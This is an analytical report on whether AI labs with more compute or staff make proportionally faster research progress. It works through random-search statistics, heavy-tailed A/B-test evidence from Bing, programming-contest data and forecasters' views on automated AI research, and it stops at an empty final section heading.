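# Whether larger AI labs progress proportionally faster, as they should if research were mostly random

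## The argument and the claims behind it

AI labs, the organisations that build large AI models, spend heavily on research into how to build better ones. Some have thousands of staff and whole data centres, while others have a few dozen people and rented machines. According to a simple argument, if useful discoveries come mostly by chance, a lab with ten times the resources can make ten times as many attempts and should find improvements about ten times as fast. If large labs turn out not to progress in that proportion, one might conclude that discovery is not mostly chance and that knowing what to try matters a lot.

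The answer matters for forecasting as well as for competition between companies. Some forecasts of the next few years depend on what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves, when a lab could add hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers. How much this would speed up research depends on how a lab's output changes with its size.

Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, until its outputs fit a large body of data. An experiment is one trial of an idea. In AI, it is usually a training or evaluation run to test whether a change helps, such as a different arrangement of the network or a different mix of data. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from the power used for the final training of a product or for answering users' requests. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI,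 a research institute that follows trends in AI, attributes most of the labs' compute spending to experiments. Headcount means the number of researchers and engineers.

Labs run experiments to make algorithmic progress, which means improving methods or data so that the same training compute produces a more capable model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of this improvement might come from better data rather than better algorithms, and much of the measured gain might come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a lab could show faster progress just by training bigger models, without discovering anything its rivals had not.

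Research taste is harder to define. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, described it in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He meant the quality of a lab's best researchers, specifically how well they learn from data and how much they get out of the available compute by running the right experiments instead of haphazardly running useless ones.

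### The inference, step by step

Suppose a small lab runs 100 experiments a year and a large lab runs 1,000. If one experiment in fifty yields a useful finding at both labs, the small lab can expect two findings a year and the large lab twenty. Suppose each finding cuts the compute needed to train a model of a given ability by 5 per cent. After a year, the small lab needs about 90 per cent of the compute it needed before, and the large lab needs about 36 per cent (0.95 to the twentieth power). Because these savings compound, it is fairest to compare how long each lab takes to make the same progress. The small lab needs ten years to get as far as the large lab gets in one.

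In symbols, let a lab run *N* experiments a year with hit rate *p*, and let *g* be the average gain from a finding, on a scale where gains add (the logarithm of the compute saving is such a scale). Expected progress per year is then *N* × *p* × *g*. Multiply *N* by *k*, leave *p* and *g* alone, and progress rises *k*-fold. This is the proportional prediction, and it rests on three premises:

1. Each experiment has about the same small chance of success, whoever chose it.
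2. A larger lab runs proportionally more experiments.
3. The findings add up, and they stay with the lab that made them.

Therefore a lab's progress is proportional to its size.

Randomness enters the argument only through the assumption that every experiment has the same chance of success, whichever lab runs it. A lab of gifted researchers with a hit rate of 10 per cent would also double its progress by doubling its experiments, as long as the added ones were as well chosen as the old ones. Finding that progress rises in proportion to size would therefore not prove that discovery is random. The assumption of equal chances allows comparisons between different labs, because it implies that even labs with very different people should differ in progress only by the number of experiments they run.

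A failed prediction is just as hard to interpret. If the large lab progresses three times as fast as the small one rather than ten, at least one premise must be false, but we can't tell which from the ratio alone. The large lab's hit rate may have been 0.6 per cent instead of 2, because it had used up its good ideas and moved on to worse ones. The hit rate may have stayed at 2 per cent while the lab ran only 300 experiments, because its other machines were serving customers. Or the lab may have made all twenty findings, but they overlapped so much that together they were worth six.

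Findings may also have leaked between the labs. If each lab picks up a quarter of what the other discovers, the small lab ends the year with seven findings and the large one with twenty and a half, a ratio of about three, even though the result of every experiment was pure luck. Of these explanations, only the lower hit rate bears on whether research depends on luck or skill. Anyone who cites large labs' disappointing record as evidence that taste matters has to rule out the others.

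### Trial and error

The full argument has no obvious author. Its parts appear separately, and the people who come closest to stating it don't claim strict proportion. Outside AI, the closest statement of it is a remark by Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which *The one skill that made Amazon's CEO wildly successful* (Gregersen and Cianciolo, 2015) quotes from a research interview. Bezos said that a company that goes from a hundred experiments to a thousand will "dramatically" increase the number of innovations it produces, but he didn't say the increase would be tenfold. The reason he gave was that experiments rarely turn out as expected and teach a great deal. That doesn't fit a lottery, where a losing ticket doesn't help the buyer choose the next one. If experiments do teach, later ones should be better chosen than earlier ones, and the hit rate is not constant. He added that Amazon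 had tried to make experiments cheaper so that it could run more of them, which a company can do without growing.

Gwern Branwen argues forcefully for the role of chance in AI research in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (August 2024). Branwen is a pseudonymous writer who saw early that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. He holds that researchers write their papers as pleasing stories that leave out how the discovery really happened. A researcher who knows that her own result owed much to luck therefore thinks she is an exception, and wrongly assumes that other labs work by deep insight. Branwen believes that trial and error, serendipity, data and compute play an enormous part at every lab, and that compute comes first because nobody can do trial and error without it.

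He says a small difference in a network's design or in the settings of a training run can determine whether an idea works at all. A team with only enough compute for a few tries will typically see the idea fail and move on. A team with more compute can keep going until some version works, then simplify it, find out why it worked and make it robust. One of his examples is AlphaZero, the game-playing program from the lab DeepMind. While tuning the program's settings automatically, DeepMind noticed that it could remove more and more of the search through possible moves and get better models. Only a lab able to train many versions could have noticed this.

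Another example is the residual network, or ResNet, which lets signals skip over layers so that researchers can train much deeper networks. By Branwen's account, the idea was already in print in 1988. It worked, but at too small a scale for practical use, and researchers forgot it until 2015.

This evidence supports the importance of compute better than it supports the idea that experiments have equal chances of success. Ten times as many tiny experiments with residual networks in 1988 would probably have changed little, because researchers needed larger ones. And when a team fails repeatedly, then finds something that works and improves it quickly, its experiments' chances of success change a great deal along the way. Branwen also seems to think it matters who chooses. Elsewhere in the interview, he expects companies in which a human chief executive picks among proposals from AI workers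 to beat companies that AI runs alone, because the latter would keep making choices that look justifiable but do not work out in the long term.

### More people or more compute

"Size" in the argument could mean staff or machines, and the choice matters. Patel questioned the value of extra staff in his conversation with Kokotajlo, to explain why he doubted that millions of AI researchers would set off an explosion of progress. His friends at the labs had told him that the core team for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, has perhaps 20 to 30 people, and that this team finds the algorithmic breakthroughs. If headcount were so valuable, Patel argued, Google DeepMind would put the smartest people from all of Google on the problem, and OpenAI would hire every Harvard mathematics PhD and train them up in six months. He granted that labs are hiring,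 but not as if a shortage of people were holding them back. He added that even if one Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, as the old saying goes, ten would not have been worth 400,000.

The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't support either side on whether research is mostly luck. If compute limits the number of experiments a lab can run, a thousand extra mathematicians would give it no more chances at a discovery, so even a lab that believed discovery was pure chance would keep its team small. The hiring pattern is, however, evidence against using headcount to measure a lab's size.

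Kokotajlo conceded the point about numbers. His group's scenario, *AI 2027*, assumes massive diminishing returns to having more minds work in parallel. He listed four inputs to AI research: the taste of the best researchers, the number of researchers, the speed at which each one thinks, and the compute for experiments. Speed hardly varies among humans, but the scenario has AI researchers thinking 20 and later 90 times as fast. Once a lab has hundreds of thousands of them, he argued, adding more does little, and taste and compute hold it back. For that stage his group guessed, based on a model rather than any lab's record, that algorithmic progress would be 25 times as fast as without AI help. Anyone who treats taste as a bottleneck has already given up the assumption that all labs' experiments are equally likely to succeed, because Kokotajlo defines taste as what makes one lab's experiments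 more likely to succeed than another's.

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google's Gemini models, told Patel that the Gemini programme would go maybe five times faster with ten times the compute. *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* reproduces the exchange. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, but if progress rises as a power of compute, Douglas's figures imply an exponent of about 0.7, and doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Douglas was answering a hypothetical offhand, but his estimate is fairly close to the proportional prediction, and much closer than anything Patel or Kokotajlo would allow for headcount.

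Patel asked why, in that case, labs do not move machines from their big training runs to experiments. Douglas replied that every pre-training team has to divide its compute between research and scaling up the best thing it has found so far. So a lab with ten times the machines may not have ten times the research compute, and an outsider who knows only the lab's total compute may misjudge how many experiments it runs.

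Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much mental labour. The main findings were that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, but that the added labour could still draw far more insight from the same compute, partly through better experimental design. This is weak evidence, because it comes from five people imagining a situation that none of them has been in. But if they are right about design, how much a lab learns depends on more than the number of experiments it runs.

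*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 thought experiment, separates the role of staff from that of computing more clearly. It compares two imaginary companies that use the same total computing, equal to one Nvidia H100 chip running for 10 million years. NormalCorp has 4,000 researchers and engineers and uses the computing over a year. SlowCorp has 800, none of them better than today's median at a leading AI company, and must use it all in a week on 50 times as many chips.

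If compute alone determined the number of experiments and every experiment had the same chance of success, the two companies would make equal progress. The essay's guess, which is only an intuition, is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in at most about a tenth of its year. A reader who shares that intuition must reject at least one of the two assumptions. They must believe either that compute alone doesn't determine the number of experiments, because 800 people could not set up that many in a week, or that the chances aren't equal, because experiments go better when people have time to learn from the last batch before choosing the next.

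### Whether findings add up, and who keeps them

The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams need not make twice as much progress as one, even though two factories with the same equipment make twice as many goods as one. Two teams might do the same work, and a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing because everyone can use the first at once. Adding researchers speeds up progress only as far as someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, run them in parallel and combine the results.

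Trammell sees two obstacles to this in AI. First, some of the computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra machines allow more streams of experiments without shortening any single stream. Second, researchers, whether people or AI agents, have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's plans. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein, because the copies would all have shared the same biases.

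His argument is theoretical, and he says hardly anyone has studied how large the effect is. But it does show that even if research were pure luck, larger labs would not necessarily progress proportionally faster. Two attempts that lead to the same fact are worth no more than one, because the lab needs to learn it only once.

Findings can also spread to other labs. For example, Trammell mentions that human researchers sometimes leave a leading lab to start a competitor. Any such spillover, where others use a finding without having paid for its discovery, brings small labs closer to large ones regardless of hit rates.

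Small organisations that beat large ones look like the clearest evidence against the argument. Epoch AI says that labs short of compute might outdo rivals with more of it through good research taste. The same puzzle came up around a debate in late 2021 between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects technologies to improve gradually, while Yudkowsky thinks the decisive advances come from finding a secret ingredient. Yudkowsky's example is the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than a version of earlier failed ones with four times the wingspan.

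A reader of the debate asked Christiano how his view explains small startups succeeding where large companies have failed. The reader anticipated the answer that the startup was alone in working on its particular problem, and objected that one can always make this true by defining the field narrowly enough. Christiano replied that startups that make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal seem rare to him, and that they account for a very small share of technological progress, however one measures it.

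He gave no figures to support his impression. Even if he is right, the proportional prediction implies that small firms make a small share of the progress. Startups that ran 2 per cent of an industry's experiments and made 2 per cent of its progress would fit the prediction, so their share means little unless it is compared with what they spent. The worry about boundaries applies here too, because twenty people who work on only one problem may run more experiments on it than a giant company does, which would make them the larger lab for that problem.

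Another reader raised what seems to be the most important objection here, that one must look at all the startups and not only the winner. Among a hundred small firms, a few will do far better than their size would suggest through luck alone, and people remember those few. A small lab overtaking a large one is therefore evidence against chance only if it would rarely happen by chance alone.

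## What random discovery predicts about size

If discovery is mostly random, nobody can tell beforehand which experiments will work. Even if luck alone decides which ones do, the progress a lab gains from running more of them depends on how the results combine. A lab that can use every improvement it finds should expect ten times the progress from ten times the experiments. It should not expect this if it has room for only one improvement and keeps the best, or if it is drawing on a fixed pool of ideas, where a new result counts only if it beats all the earlier ones.

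### When every find counts

The formula *N* × *p* × *g* describes a lab whose finds arrive independently and whose gains add together. The finds follow a Poisson process, which means they come at a steady average rate and the time since the last one doesn't help predict when the next will come. At a hit rate of 1 per cent, a lab that runs 100 experiments a year can expect one find, and a lab that runs 1,000 can expect ten.

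The size of the gap between the same two labs depends on how they are compared. Each experiment fails with probability 0.99, so the small lab's 100 experiments all fail with probability 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 per cent. It therefore has a 63 per cent chance of at least one find in a year, while the large lab's chance is above 99.99 per cent. These yearly chances understate the effect of size, which the average wait for a find shows in full. A lab with a hit rate of *p* needs 1/*p* experiments on average to get a find, or 100 here. That takes the small lab a year and the large lab about five weeks.

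The small lab's record is also much more erratic. The number of finds in a year typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, or one find for the small lab and about three for the large one. The small lab finds nothing in 37 per cent of years and makes two or more finds in 26 per cent. The large lab makes between 4 and 16 finds in about 96 per cent of years. One year's results are therefore almost useless for judging the small lab, though they are fairly informative about the large one.

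Discoveries also differ in size, which can skew comparisons in the opposite direction. Suppose that one experiment in a hundred yields an ordinary discovery worth 1 unit, and one in a thousand yields a big one worth 100. On average, the small lab gains 11 units a year and the large lab 110, so the proportional prediction holds exactly. But the small lab makes no big discovery in 90 per cent of years and usually ends the year with 0, 1 or 2 units. The large lab makes at least one in 63 per cent of years, and its typical total is around 110. In a comparison of two typical years, the large lab would therefore look a hundred times as productive. The ratio returns to ten only over several decades, once the small lab has made its share of big discoveries. So if a few discoveries account for most progress, a short record can make large labs look better than proportional even if they are no more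 skilled.

Whether gains add up depends on what the lab is improving. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) model product experiments at internet companies and assume that the gains do add up. In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users who see the old version. The company can adopt every change that helps, because adopting one doesn't rule out another. According to the paper, some people in the industry initially wanted to test changes in all their combinations, in case one change altered the effect of another, while others wanted to run many tests side by side and analyse each separately. Companies moved towards separate analysis, which Azevedo and colleagues take as a sign that adding up the gains is a reasonable simplification.

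Some AI research is like this. A lab can use both a cleaner data set and a better training schedule for the same model, but it has to choose between two rival designs for the same part of the network, however good both are.

### When only the best result counts

Suppose a lab needs a design for one part of its next model. It tries *n* candidates and keeps the best. Each candidate's quality is a random draw from the same distribution, so skill in choosing candidates plays no role. How much better is the best of 100 than the best of 10?

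If discovery is random, how much a larger lab gains depends on how common very large outcomes are, which statisticians call the tail of the distribution. As a rule of thumb, the best of *n* draws is about the value that a single new draw has a one in *n* chance of beating. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) proves a general theorem of this sort, linking the best draw to the number of draws and the shape of the tail for any continuous distribution. Four cases show how much the shape matters.

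If quality has a ceiling, more draws soon add little. For example, if *n* draws are made uniformly at random between 0 and 1, they divide the interval into *n* + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the best draw averages *n*/(*n* + 1). That is 0.91 for 10 draws and 0.99 for 100.

The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper limit, but its tail thins out very fast. The expected best of *n* draws rises roughly as the square root of 2 ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is 1.54 standard deviations above the average for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100.

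The exponential distribution has a somewhat thicker tail, and its expected best is easy to work out with light bulbs. If *n* bulbs last a year on average and don't age, so that a bulb still burning is as good as new, the first one fails after 1/*n* of a year on average. The next of the remaining *n* − 1 bulbs fails after a further 1/(*n* − 1) of a year on average, and so on. The longest-lived bulb therefore lasts 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* years on average, which is 2.93 years for 10 bulbs and 5.19 for 100.

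In a Pareto distribution, very large outcomes are much more common. The chance that a draw exceeds *x* is 1/*x*^α for any *x* above 1, where α is the tail index. With an index of 2, a result twice as large is a quarter as likely. Using the rule of thumb, we set this chance equal to 1/*n* and get a best result of about *n*^(1/α) from *n* draws. Once *n* is reasonably large, the expected best is this figure times a constant, Γ(1 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant cancels when we compare two labs, so ten times as many draws multiply the expected best by about 10^(1/α).

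| What counts as progress | 10 experiments | 100 experiments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all finds, at a 1% hit rate | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Best draw, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Best draw, normal | 1.54 | 2.51 | 1.6 |
| Best draw, exponential | 2.93 | 5.19 | 1.8 |
| Best draw, Pareto with tail index 2 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 3.1 |
| Best draw, Pareto with tail index 1.3 | 23 | 136 | 5.8 |
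| Number of records broken | 2.9 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The ratio gets close to ten only as the tail index falls towards 1, and at 1.1 it is still about 8. At 1 or below, the expected best is infinite, because enormous outcomes are so common that the average never converges. The median best is still finite, and it rises tenfold or more.

For the thinner tails, the ratio also depends on where the lab starts. Going from 100 exponential draws to 1,000 multiplies the expected best by only 1.4, compared with 1.8 for going from 10 to 100. With Pareto draws the multiple stays nearly the same at every size, so progress rises as a fixed power of the number of experiments. In models of research output, economists call this power the parallelisation exponent. They often explain a value below 1 by duplicated work or poor coordination, but in this model it comes from luck alone. Sholto Douglas guessed that the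 Gemini programme would go five times faster with ten times the compute. Pure chance would produce the same speedup if only the best idea counted and the tail index were about 1.4, so his guess isn't evidence against randomness, even though it falls short of tenfold.

These ratios compare how far the best result lies above zero. For a lab, zero would naturally be the design it already uses. If most candidates are worse than that design, ten draws may produce nothing better, and a lab that makes a hundred can gain far more than the table indicates.

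In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written for the RAND Corporation, Nelson (1959) asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run. He thought parallel projects made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and could build prototypes for little compared with the cost of the whole system. The exponential case shows why the cost of prototypes matters. The *n*th draw adds 1/*n* to the expected best, so the eleventh adds 0.09 and the hundred-and-first adds 0.01. If each trial costs *c*, in the same units, a lab should stop at about 1/*c* trials, and halving the cost doubles the number worth running. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found the same inverse relation between cost and the number of trials worth running, using a "dartboard experiment" in which many projects had small values and a few had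 very large ones.

Even with a thin tail, large labs can still make large gains if their number of draws grows fast enough. Jones starts from the premise that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Ten ingredients can be combined in 2 to the power 10, or 1,024, ways, and 100 ingredients in about 10 to the power 30. If the value of each combination is drawn from an exponential distribution, the best of the larger set is about nine times as good as the best of the smaller. Ten times the ingredients therefore bring nearly ten times the progress, even without a Pareto distribution.

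Jones uses this result to explain how a whole economy can keep growing exponentially. But no lab can run 10^30 experiments, so the result would help a large lab only if its researchers had the skill to dismiss nearly all combinations without testing them.

### When ideas come from a fixed pool

In the best-only case above, a lab searches once. If it keeps searching the same pool every year, a new result counts only if it beats everything the lab has already found, and this changes how size affects progress.

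The first experiment always sets a record. The second beats it with probability 1/2, and the *k*th is the best so far with probability 1/*k*, because the best of *k* random draws is equally likely to come at any position. The expected number of records in *n* draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, which is 2.9 for 10 draws and 5.2 for 100. The same sum gave the average life of the longest-lasting bulb, but here it holds for every continuous distribution, because only the ranking of the results matters.

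If a lab that runs 100 experiments a year and one that runs 1,000 start searching equally rich pools at the same time, the small lab breaks 5.2 records on average in the first year and the large one 7.5. In the second year each breaks about 0.7, because both double their total number of experiments, and doubling the total always adds about 0.7 records. In the third year each breaks about 0.4. The large lab keeps its early lead of 2.3 records, but after the first year it gains no faster than the small one.

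An outsider who compared the two labs' yearly progress in this situation would find that size made no difference. In the second year, the small lab would break as many records as the large one with a tenth of the experiments, so its hit rate would be ten times as high. Although every experiment was a random draw, the outsider might attribute the higher rate to better judgement.

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) builds a theory of economic growth on this kind of search. Over about four decades, US research employment rose sixfold, while the rates of patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In Kortum's model, researchers draw new production techniques at random, and a technique counts as a breakthrough and leads to a patent only if it beats the best one known, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology improves.

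This can fit the history because the chance that a new draw sets a record is one over the number of draws so far. The rate of breakthroughs therefore equals the number of new draws divided by the total, which is the growth rate of the total. A sixfold rise over forty years is growth of about 4.6 per cent a year. If the total grows at a steady percentage, breakthroughs arrive at a steady rate, even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

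How much each breakthrough is worth again depends on the tail. With a Pareto distribution, each record beats the last by the same percentage on average, and Kortum shows that productivity then grows in proportion to the growth of the research stock, the total of past research. A lab that has run the same number of experiments every year for ten years adds a tenth to its stock by doing so for another year, whether it is large or small. If one such lab is ten times the size of another, its technology is better by a factor of about 10^(1/α), but it doesn't improve by a larger percentage each year. A lab would keep improving faster than its rivals only if it kept expanding by a larger percentage than they did.

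This evidence follows one economy over time rather than comparing large and small organisations, and patents per researcher could have fallen for other reasons, perhaps because firms chose to patent less of what they found. Kortum's model also allows past research to improve the distribution that researchers draw from, so the pool isn't strictly fixed. But if past research improved the distribution too much, the model could no longer explain the fall in patents per researcher.

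For AI labs, the most important question may be whether the pool of promising ideas is running out. If every find opens up new ideas as promising as the old ones, the pool never runs down, and progress is again proportional to the number of experiments. More computing power could have the same effect by making old ideas worth another try, as Gwern Branwen says it did for residual networks. A large lab that could afford the next scale first would then have a fresh pool to itself for a while.

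### How common very large finds are

The tail index determines whether size brings a modest or a large gain when only the best idea counts. Researchers can estimate it for internet companies because these companies run thousands of experiments a year and measure each one the same way.

Azevedo and colleagues used tests from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They kept only experiments on similar parts of the product and excluded any with signs of technical problems, because a few faulty measurements can look like the results of a few spectacular ideas. About 1,500 experiments remained, with an average of about 19 million users each. The main measure was the proportion of searches in which users found what they were looking for.

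Most changes did almost nothing. The average measured effect was 0.001 per cent, and the middle half of the results spanned only 0.036 percentage points. But the best result was a gain of 1.5 per cent, about 24 standard deviations above the average. If the effects followed a bell curve, such a result would almost never occur. People at the company valued even a 1 per cent improvement at hundreds of millions of dollars.

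To estimate the tail index, the researchers first plotted the largest effects by size and rank, both on logarithmic scales. A Pareto tail gives a straight line on such a plot, with a slope equal to the index. The slope was 1.29 for the main measure and between 0.86 and 1.93 for three other short-term measures. These figures are based on the 30 largest effects for each measure and include losses as well as gains, so the researchers preferred a statistical model that uses all the data and allows for measurement error. This model gave an index between 1 and 2. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses a figure of 1.31 based on these estimates. It also cites evidence of fat tails, meaning unusually common large effects, at Facebook and eBay.

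With an index of 1.31, a gain ten times as large is about twenty times as rare. If Bing could keep only its best idea, ten times as many tests would make that idea nearly six times as good. Because Bing can keep every good idea, its total gain is on average proportional to the number of tests. But an index below 2 makes the variance infinite. The total depends so heavily on the few largest finds that it approaches its average very slowly, as with the small lab that waits years for a find worth 100 units.

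*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on online experiments, describes a rare, large find at Bing. A simple change to how it displayed advertisements took one engineer a few days and was worth more than $100 million a year, yet the company had delayed it for months. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple feature brings an improvement that big only once every few years. If that means once every three years, each experiment has about a one in 30,000 chance of producing one, and a company that ran 100 equally promising experiments a year would wait 300 years on average.

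Smaller successes are far more frequent. Bing's engineers wrote on its blog that fewer than a third of ideas improve the measure they target, and that the share at Bing is even lower. A hit rate therefore means little without a stated minimum gain that counts as a hit.

Azevedo and colleagues conclude that Bing's experiments were larger than necessary. They estimate that testing more ideas on fewer users each would raise the total gain almost in proportion to the number of ideas. Smaller tests measure each idea less precisely, but they still detect the very large effects, which make up most of the value. According to the paper, many small tests are better than a few large ones when the tail index is below about 3. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), also recommends trying more ideas when tails are very fat.

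Part of this result follows from the assumptions. The model draws every idea independently from the same distribution and adds up the gains, so more ideas would bring proportionally more progress if testing were perfect. The finding that testing each idea less carefully loses little comes from the data. According to the paper, Bing could test 20 per cent more ideas if it stopped screening out weak-looking ones. That would raise the gain by nearly 20 per cent only if the rejected ideas were as good as the others. The researchers have some reason to think so, since experienced engineers at Bing reported that "we are poor at assessing the value of ideas", but the data don't include ideas that Bing never tested.

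Measurement error also complicates counting finds. In the 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues, the typical error of a Bing experiment is about seven times the scale of a typical idea's true effect, so most small measured improvements are due to luck. A large measured improvement is more likely to be real, because the distribution of true effects has a fat tail, which makes large true effects more common than errors of that size. If a change must gain more than 0.01 per cent to be worth adopting, the company should require a measured effect of at least 2.4 times its standard error, rather than the usual 2 or so. A lab that runs ten times as many experiments and accepts every apparent improvement will report ten times as many finds, including ten times as many that aren't real.

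The authors warn against applying their estimate to smaller or newer products, let alone to different fields. An AI training method is very different from a change to a search page, and its value may show only in an expensive run. The little evidence on AI also suggests a fat tail, since Epoch AI thinks a handful of changes may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. But nobody has measured a tail index for AI research ideas, as the authors did for Bing.

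### Whether more contestants produce a better winner

A/B tests show how ideas vary in value, but we still have to calculate from them how more attempts improve the best result. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) observed this effect directly in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants into "rooms" of at most 20, and people competed mainly against others in their room. Since many rooms worked on the same problem, the researchers could compare the best scores in rooms of 15 and rooms of 20.

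The room sizes differed largely by accident, because the number of entrants seldom divided evenly by 20 and some people who signed up didn't appear. The study covers 645 problems and 9,661 room-problem pairs, and it adjusts for the contestants' earlier ratings.

Each additional contestant lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from an average of 283. The researchers attribute this to people trying less hard when they have less chance of winning. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The extra attempt therefore offset most or all of the effect of reduced effort on the best score, a benefit the researchers call the parallel path effect.

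They then separated routine problems from uncertain ones. The routine problems, about half the total, each belonged to a single field, such as simple mathematics, and could usually be solved by a standard method. One was to work out how far a stack of overlapping playing cards could reach over the edge of a table, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. The uncertain problems combined several fields. One was to calculate the probability of scoring in a three-a-side basketball game, which required geometry, graph theory and mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

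Each additional contestant lowered the best score by 5.5 points on single-field problems and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined fields. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant, but the standard errors are large enough that the 2.2-point gain could well be zero. Extra attempts helped more when it was unclear which approach would work, as the theory of random search predicts.

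Even taken at face value, the gain is small. Increasing the number of contestants by a third, from 15 to 20, would raise the best score by about 11 points, or 3.5 per cent of the average winning score. With independent draws from an exponential distribution, the same increase would raise the best score by about 8 per cent, and with Pareto draws with an index of 2, by about 15 per cent. Some of the shortfall is due to the contest rules, which set a maximum number of points for each problem, so no solution could score many times as much as a good one. The contest therefore resembles the case with a ceiling, where extra draws help least.

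The loss of effort doesn't carry over directly to AI labs. Starting a second training run doesn't make the first one less productive, though researchers competing for the same promotion might try less hard. The study supports the view that extra attempts help more when uncertainty is greater, but nearly all its rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so we can't use it to estimate how much a lab ten times the size would gain.

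### One large lab against twenty small ones

If discovery were pure luck, a lab's chance of making a discovery first would also depend on its share of all experiments. Suppose one lab runs 1,000 experiments a year and twenty others run 100 each, all with the same 1 per cent hit rate. The large lab runs a third of the 3,000 experiments. Each experiment is equally likely to be the first to succeed, so the large lab has a one in three chance of making the discovery first, and the small labs together have a two in three chance.

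If discovery were pure luck, the breakthrough would most likely come from a startup, because there are many startups. In the race with twenty small labs, each small lab has one chance in thirty of winning. With 200 small labs, the large lab would come first less than 5 per cent of the time, but it would still be ten times as likely to win as any particular small lab.

The same odds apply when only the best result counts. The best result across all the labs is equally likely to be any of the 3,000, so it belongs to the large lab with probability one third. Whether the tail is thin or fat affects how far ahead the best result is, but not the odds of which lab has it. Counting which labs hold the lead is therefore a better test of equal chances than measuring each lab's progress, because the prediction doesn't require knowing how the gains combine.

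Each of the twenty small labs makes an average of one find a year, but in any given year there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one of them will make three or more, and a 32 per cent chance that at least one will make four or more. A lab that has such a year should still be expected to make one find the next year, the same as the other small labs.

The comparison should therefore use finds per lab and include every lab. The proportional prediction is that the large lab makes about ten finds a year and the twenty small ones make about one each, or twenty in total. If a tenfold difference in size instead made a lab only three times as productive, the large lab would make 3 of every 23 finds, or about four in thirty. Under the proportional prediction, it would make four or fewer of thirty finds only about once in eighty tries, so thirty finds would be enough to cast serious doubt on it.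 Leaving out the small labs that found nothing would understate the large lab's advantage. If the proportional prediction is true, about seven of the twenty small labs find nothing in an average year. Dropping them raises the small labs' average from 1 to about 1.6, which makes the large lab look only about six times as productive as a small one, instead of ten times.

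## Skill in choosing experiments

So far, this report has assumed that every experiment has the same chance of success, whoever chooses it. People who call research mostly random may mean only that nobody can tell whether a given experiment will work, that nobody chooses experiments better than anyone else, or that the result of one experiment doesn't help anyone choose the next. Research can be random in one of these ways but not the others.

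### What "random" can mean

Suppose two researchers each run 100 experiments a year, and on average 2 per cent of the first researcher's experiments succeed and 6 per cent of the second's. Neither knows in advance which experiments will succeed. A colleague who always predicted failure would be right 98 per cent of the time about the first researcher and 94 per cent about the second, but the second has three times as many successes on average. One year's results may not show who chooses better, because the first researcher does at least as well as the second in about one year in ten.

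Labs can therefore differ greatly in skill even if results are unpredictable. The prediction that larger labs progress proportionally faster requires the stronger assumption that no lab is better than another at choosing what to try.

Experiments can also share an assumption, which makes progress more erratic without changing the average. Suppose a lab bases each year's 1,000 experiments on a single new hunch, which has a one in ten chance of being right. If the hunch is right, a tenth of the experiments work, and if it is wrong, none do. The lab still averages ten finds a year, but it gets about a hundred in one year out of ten and none in the other nine.

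Learning from results does change the average. Suppose a researcher is tuning the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. As the rate increases, performance rises to a single peak and then falls, and the measurements have no noise. Ten evenly spaced trials run all at once narrow the peak's location to about 18 per cent of the original range. Ten trials run one after another, each chosen using the earlier results, can narrow it to 1.3 per cent. It would take about 150 simultaneous trials to match that.

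AI researchers once had good reason to choose such settings at random. In 2012, James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random trials often beat a regular grid, because usually only a few settings matter and nobody knows beforehand which ones. A grid of 100 trials over two settings tests only ten values of each, while 100 random trials test a hundred. Random search is still a common baseline, but even in this routine kind of search, researchers can now save a lot of compute by learning from earlier results. They use earlier trials to predict good settings, stop weak runs early, or tune a small model and transfer its settings to a large one.

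### Adding taste to the arithmetic

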